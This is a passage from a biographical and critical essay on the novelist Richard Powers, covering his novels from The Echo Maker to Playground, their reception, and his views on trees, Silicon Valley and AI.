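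He dictated the novel to a tablet computer with speech-recognition software because he had always wanted to feel "completely disembodied" while writing. That was an odd ambition for a book in which a man reasons wrongly because he doesn't feel what he should. Each scene stays close to one character, and even a sentence about someone crossing a room reflects how that person thinks. Powers knew that readers might mistake a character's opinions for his own.

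*The Echo Maker* won the National Book Award on November 15, 2006. The judges had named it one of five finalists before it reached bookstores. It was also a finalist for the 2007 Pulitzer Prize, which Cormac McCarthy won for *The Road*. Powers later said he owed the National Book Award to an essay on his novels by the critic John Leonard, which had "put me on the map". He was speaking to Leonard's son in an interview for Salon, *The astonishing power of Richard Powers*. The essay was several years old when the novel won, so it can hardly have decided the award, though it may well have made judges more willing to read a new Powers novel.

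*Generosity: An Enhancement* came out in September 2009. Its heroine is a young Algerian woman in Chicago who is so steadily happy that a geneticist looks for the cause in her genes. When he started the book in 2006, Powers told the University of Illinois News Bureau that it was about new reproductive technologies and how far people would go in "writing our future".

### "Cerebral"

Williams told Powers in 1998 that he often saw the novels called "cerebral." Some critics used the word as praise. In a blurb on the Otto Bookstore's page for *Galatea 2.2*, Michiko Kakutani of the New York Times calls the book "a cerebral thriller" and also finds it emotionally compelling. Leonard admitted that *The Gold Bug Variations* had hurt his head, and asked why a novel shouldn't hurt a head that needed it. Louis B. Jones had made the case against Powers when he called the characters in that novel slight.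 Such complaints reflect a suspicion that Powers starts with a subject and then makes up people to discuss it. He came close to confirming this when he told Pellegrin that he was by temperament a top-down writer, who starts from the theme.

Powers told Williams that the label had been "a hard rap to shake" and that he tried to include both head and heart. He granted that dramatic scenes move readers more than explanation, but said that explanation can connect more things and that he wanted to use both. He went further with Michod, arguing that novels of ideas and novels of character are not opposites. He said that people want knowledge as passionately as anything else, that their theories about the world matter to them emotionally, and that "voiced idea is character". He also cited neuroscientists who had found that reasoning depends on the brain's emotional processes.

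The neuroscience does not help his case much, because if all thought depends on emotion, so do the thoughts of a reader who is bored by a page about DNA. His point about character is stronger because it suggests a test of whether an idea matters to the character who holds it. Weber passes this test, since he has built his career on explaining how damaged brains deceive themselves and suffers when he has to apply the explanation to his own brain. P-, the narrator who lectures on Ford and Benjamin in *Three Farmers*, is harder to defend this way, and Powers agreed with Pellegrin that the lecturing was more open there than in any later book.

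His practice also changed over the years. He told Morrow in 2000 that he had gradually moved away from the top-down novel, which pleased one kind of reader and dismayed another. He told Michod that the plot of *The Echo Maker* came to him long before its theme, although in his other accounts the cranes and the reading about recognition come first. The novel's Mark Schluter is clearer evidence of the change. Powers thought critics had exaggerated the number of geniuses in his fiction, but he acknowledged to Owens that he had never built a novel around the mind of someone like Mark, who had dropped out of college and worked in a slaughterhouse.

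## Stanford, The Overstory and the later novels, 2010–2026

### Stanford and *Orfeo*

Powers was a visiting writer at Stanford University in 2010 and again in 2013. He helped out in the laboratory of the biochemist Aaron Straight there, after mostly listening to scientists at the Beckman Institute. In August 2013 the university announced that he would be its Phil and Penny Knight Professor of Creative Writing, an endowed chair. According to Salon, he moved into a house in the middle of campus that October.

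Powers used details from Straight's laboratory in *Orfeo*, which came out in January 2014. He probably gathered them on his first visit, since the book must have been nearly finished by the second. The novel's hero, Peter Els, is a retired composer who has set up a genetics laboratory at home. Homeland Security agents take him for a bioterrorist, and he runs. The artist Steve Kurtz came under similar suspicion in 2004. He called 911 when his wife died, and the police found his home laboratory suspicious and brought in the FBI.

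Powers told Salon that he wanted the book to have the shape of the music Els writes. The story of Els's few days on the run alternates with episodes from his past, which also retell the history of twentieth-century composition. Powers compared this structure to a ritornello, a baroque form in which one passage keeps returning between contrasting ones. The returning story takes on a different meaning as the episodes catch up with the present. Tweets that Els writes near the end appear throughout the book and make little sense until the reader reaches that point.

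Els wants music that is new and even dangerous but still belongs to a tradition that listeners can follow. Powers thought recording had made this harder. His interviewer objected that his own son was always discovering music, and Powers agreed that this was the best side of the change. But he explained punk as the result of scarcity: when a teenager had two radio stations and one record store, everyone tired of the same songs at once and somebody revolted. Once everybody can hear everything, he argued, nothing can sound radically new. Both men may have been right, because a listener can benefit from more choice even if music as a whole stops developing.

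Critics had been calling Powers's work cerebral for years, and in KPBS's *A Strange Composition* (2014) he said he identified with composers caught between "wanting to make it new and wanting to make it loved".

### The redwoods above Palo Alto

Powers lived in Silicon Valley, between San Francisco Bay and the Santa Cruz Mountains, and walked in the mountains whenever he could. In a 2018 interview with Morrow, he said that loggers had long ago stripped these hills to build and rebuild San Francisco and the towns around it, so most of the redwoods he walked under were fairly young, though they still impressed him. Occasionally he came across a tree that the loggers had missed, wider than a house and older than Christianity, and understood how much was gone.

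He also thought that without the redwoods on the hills there would have been no Silicon Valley below. This overstates the economic history, because builders could have found timber elsewhere, but it gave trees a role in human events that they had never had in his novels. He got a guidebook and began studying the trees on the Stanford campus one by one, which came from all over the world.

In 2019, Powers told the Harvard Gazette that he'd had "kind of a 'religious conversion moment'". He said in Literary Hub's *Richard Powers and Forrest Gander Radically Reimagine What a Novel Can Be* that it came when he was 55 and "pretty much totally tree blind". He turned 56 in June 2013, so if he has his age right, it happened before he took up the professorship.

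Powers told Kevin Berger in a 2018 Literary Hub profile that his first eleven novels had been "very much human-centric". *The Gold Bug Variations* had approached the subject of natural selection, but he felt he had never fully brought the nonhuman world into his fiction. This slightly understates the role of the cranes in *The Echo Maker*, though that novel's plot still centers on a man who doesn't recognize his sister.

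### From Stanford to the Smokies

"Stanford didn't work out for me," Powers told Morrow, and he gave neither a date nor a reason. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists him as a former Knight Professor. He was still at Stanford in early 2014 but had left by about the middle of 2016, when he was living in Tennessee after going back to the Midwest and spending some time in Montana. He has not said that he left because the redwoods had turned him against Silicon Valley, and so against the university that helped create it.

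Powers went to the Great Smoky Mountains for research. The region has more tree species than all of Europe, and about a quarter of the national park is old growth, forest that has never been logged. He had been stunned to read that only two to five percent of America's original forest survives. He told Morrow that walking up into the uncut part "spins your head", and he ended up staying. Berger found him near the small town of Townsend, in a house on stilts among the trees, where he had gone to finish the novel. Powers told Berger he also stayed because he "just felt healthy" there.

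The move changed how he worked. In cities, he had felt he had to write 1,000 words a day and grew anxious when he didn't. In Tennessee, he let an hour or two go by without writing. He told Vorda that he also worked on sentences while walking the trails, and usually solved them within a mile or two. According to PBS's *Why Richard Powers compares his writing process to a petri dish*, the best advice he had ever received was to "keep your petri dishes open", because Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin when mold got into his. Powers took this to mean that he should not fix his outlines too tightly, whereas he had planned his early books from the top down.

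### *The Overstory*

*The Overstory* (2018) has four parts: Roots, Trunk, Crown and Seeds. In the first, Powers tells the lives of nine Americans separately, almost as short stories, and gives trees a role in each. Nicholas Hoel, an artist, comes from a family that has photographed the same chestnut on its Iowa farm for generations. Douglas Pavlicek survives a crash in the Vietnam War by falling into a banyan. Neelay Mehta falls out of a tree as a boy, never walks again, and becomes a designer of computer games. Adam Appich, a psychologist, grew up with a father who planted a tree for each of his children.

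Five of the nine then meet during the Timber Wars, the 1990s protests against logging in the Pacific Northwest. Hoel and a student named Olivia Vandergriff, who has had visions since an electric shock briefly killed her, live for more than a year at the top of a giant redwood to stop loggers from felling it. Appich, Pavlicek and an engineer named Mimi Ma join them. The group turns to arson, and an explosion kills Vandergriff. Twenty years later, Pavlicek gives the police Appich's name to protect Ma, and Appich goes to prison.

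The others never join the group. Mehta builds virtual worlds, and a married couple, Ray Brinkman and Dorothy Cazaly, upset their neighbors by letting their suburban lawn grow wild. Patricia Westerford, a botanist, is ridiculed by her colleagues for discovering that trees send one another chemical signals, but later researchers prove her right. In *Gain* and *Plowing the Dark*, Powers had kept two stories apart to the end. With nine main characters in *The Overstory*, he could let some meet and leave others to reach the same concern alone.

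Powers said that Hoel, the introverted Midwestern artist, was the character most like himself, but that Westerford was the book's moral center. He based her discoveries partly on the work of Suzanne Simard, who studies how trees share resources through forest networks. He drew her temperament and her career as an outsider more from the botanist Diana Beresford-Kroeger. To write the protests, he read accounts of several groups, from the Sierra Club to the far more radical Earth Liberation Front, and made up composite places in northern California and southern Oregon.

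### Prizes and objections

*The Overstory* won the 2019 Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. The University of Illinois' *Former English professor and alumnus wins Pulitzer Prize in Fiction* (2019) reprints the citation, which called the novel "an ingeniously structured narrative that branches and canopies like the trees" at its core and said the trees' wonder and connectivity echo those of the people living among them. The novel had already made the Man Booker Prize shortlist, and it became a bestseller, which few people would have expected from his admired books of the 1990s.

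The review that mattered most to Powers was by the novelist Barbara Kingsolver, on the front page of the New York Times Book Review. Berger was with him when it arrived, and Powers asked him to read it first to make sure it was safe. Kingsolver wrote that he "pulls readers heart-first" into a view of life much longer than the human one. He said the review "felt like companionship" because she did not treat art and science as separate. Other reviews were good too, but he could recite lines from them that repeated the old complaint that he was all head and no heart, which still made him angry.

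Sam Jordison, in the Guardian, called the novel an "increasingly absurd melodrama". Powers conceded to Morrow that Westerford "isn't especially complicated" and has no particular moral ambiguity, which usually makes for weak drama. His defense, borrowed from Philip Roth, was that people love someone who stays game in the face of the worst, and Westerford sees more clearly than anyone else how bad things are. That may explain why a reader would like her, but she is still a spokesperson, as Powers himself calls her.

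Discussing the book's science, Powers told Morrow that research had shown trees to have agency, purpose, memory and community. Researchers can measure whether a tree releases a chemical and whether its neighbor responds, but calling this purpose is an interpretation, and one that suits a novelist who wants trees as characters. He was more careful when Morrow raised the forester Peter Wohlleben's theory that bright autumn leaves warn off insects, a theory Powers had not built into a plot. He said that he had seen little discussion of it elsewhere and did not know how widely scientists accepted it.

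Powers accepted the charge of preaching. When Berger asked whether he could join his own characters in burning things down, he found it hard to imagine. But he thought literary novelists were expected to stand back and weigh every side, and he had refused to. By treating the activists' actions as completely understandable, he said, he was "breaking the law of literary good taste". The plot is less one-sided than this suggests, since arson leads to one activist's death and another's imprisonment.

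### *Bewilderment*

Powers told Morrow that for the first time in his career he did not want to move on to another subject: "I just want to keep writing this same book, again and again." His next novel, *Bewilderment*, came out in September 2021 and was much shorter and more intimate. Theo Byrne, a widowed astrobiologist, is raising his nine-year-old son Robin, who is brilliant, angry and in despair about what people are doing to other living things. At bedtime, Theo invents planets for them to visit.

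He also lets researchers treat Robin with decoded neurofeedback, a real technique in which people learn to bring their brain activity closer to a chosen pattern. In the novel, it puts the boy in touch with his dead mother's feelings. Powers told Vorda that he took the plot from Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, which he had read at eleven. In Keyes's story, an experiment makes a man a genius; in Powers's, the treatment increases the boy's empathy instead.

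While finishing *The Overstory*, Powers had read about children who were becoming ill with grief over environmental damage, and he had never seen a story about raising such a child. *Bewilderment* reached the Booker shortlist. In LAist's *Richard Powers book Bewilderment explores life on and beyond Earth*, an interviewer asked about the hopelessness in the book. Powers called it "a strange mixture of darkness and light" and said he did hope, if hope meant a commitment to engage with the future.

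### *Playground*

*Playground* (2024) was Powers's fourteenth novel. He wrote it during a year and a half of long COVID, after catching the virus on tour for *Bewilderment*, and he told Ciabattari that the book was the closest thing to "a pure gift" he had received as a novelist. In it he returns to the oceans he had wanted to study as a boy. Evelyne Beaulieu, whose life resembles that of the oceanographer Sylvia Earle, tries an early aqualung as a girl in 1947 and is still diving in her nineties. She has settled on Makatea, a Pacific atoll that foreign companies once mined for phosphate. Its 82 residents must vote on whether to let Californian investors use it to build floating cities beyond the reach of governments.

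The novel also returns to Illinois. Todd Keane and Rafi Young meet at a Chicago prep school, compete at chess and then Go, and become roommates at the University of Illinois. Todd works there on CRIK, an early artificial intelligence project. It uses symbolic AI, in which programmers write out a machine's knowledge as facts and rules, the opposite approach to the neural network in *Galatea 2.2*. Powers had returned to the university in time to see Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to the public in 1993. He told the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Mother Ocean* that Todd had to be in the building where people were creating the browser and "couldn't have been anywhere else".

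Todd turns a simple social network into a business, Playground, when Rafi suggests letting users play against one another. With its messages and games, it looks a good deal like PLATO with advertising added, though Powers doesn't make the comparison.

Powers told the alumni association that Todd, who is obsessed with computers, and Rafi, who lives in books, are "my split personality!" The two characters in *Playground* reflect his own career, since he left physics for English and then earned his living as a programmer. He told Ciabattari that he gave Todd his own memories of a Chicago childhood. Although Rafi shares Powers's vocation, his troubled home and hunger for reading came from a close friend with whom Powers has played countless board games. Todd is white and rich, and Rafi is Black and poor. Harrison (2024), in *Playground by Richard Powers*, admired the book but was not sure that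 the scenes between people of different races were always convincing.

Todd, 57 and losing his memory to dementia, tells his story to a listener who turns out to be an AI. His account doesn't quite agree with the chapters on Makatea, and Powers explains why only at the end. Harrison accepted the ending and found it "usefully challenging". In a review for NPR, McAlpin (2024) found some strain in how Powers brought the stories together but thought the twist sly and the climax deeply affecting. Cooperman (2024), in *Richard Powers Makes Your Brain His Playground*, called Powers's descriptions of undersea life the most lyrical she had ever read.

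Mia Levitin made the sharpest complaint against Powers's later work in The Irish Times' *Playground by Richard Powers* (September 2024). She liked the seascapes but thought that Powers, after years of hearing that he was too brainy, "may have overcorrected" and was now writing for "the book-buying masses". She granted that his ecological message justified seeking a wider audience, but she found the characters and dialogue no better for it, and she saw the twist coming "from a nautical mile away". The Los Angeles Times' *Richard Powers’ latest epic* (2024) also found the characters lacking, yet called Powers "oddly neutral, even distanced", which is closer to the old complaint about braininess than to Levitin's.

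Levitin is right that Powers changed. He told Vorda that he used to write sentences that called attention to themselves and had grown more interested in simplicity with age. But he began simplifying his prose with *Galatea 2.2*, more than twenty years before he had a mass readership to please. Levitin's criticism of the characters does not depend on his motives, and two reviewers who disagreed about his style both made the same criticism.

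### On AI and technology companies

In *Playground*, Todd believes that "the Age of Humans was coming to an end" and that his machines will one day raise the dead. Harrison took the novel as a warning not to bet against machine creativity, since people have changed the test each time a computer mastered another game. That is a fair reading of the plot, but Powers has been less definite when speaking for himself.

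Powers spoke most plainly about the technology companies. In 2018 he told Morrow that Silicon Valley was full of people who prided themselves on knowing no limits, many of them determined to live forever. In September 2024 he told Flaunt magazine that people at Stanford and in the Valley were still saying "hold on just a little longer", because the singularity was coming and would defeat death. The singularity is the point at which believers expect technology to advance beyond human understanding. Powers thought that people who accepted their own mortality would find everything "infinitely dearer". He blamed a culture that mistakes life for a game someone can win.

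He sounded more uncertain about AI itself. Shortly before his tour for *Playground* in the autumn of 2024, he told Ciabattari that the next few years would bring "mind-boggling creations, and I'm not sure we're ready for them". He was working on a new story but did not know whether he would keep publishing in the same way.

In June 2025 the alumni association asked him what AI and the ocean had in common. "AI started in the ocean along with the rest of us," he answered. He described living things and digital creations as parts of one web that evolves and explores the world through play. This view makes AI part of nature, as *The Overstory* had tried to do with people. He did not address who should own the machines, a question he had been much less calm about nine months earlier.
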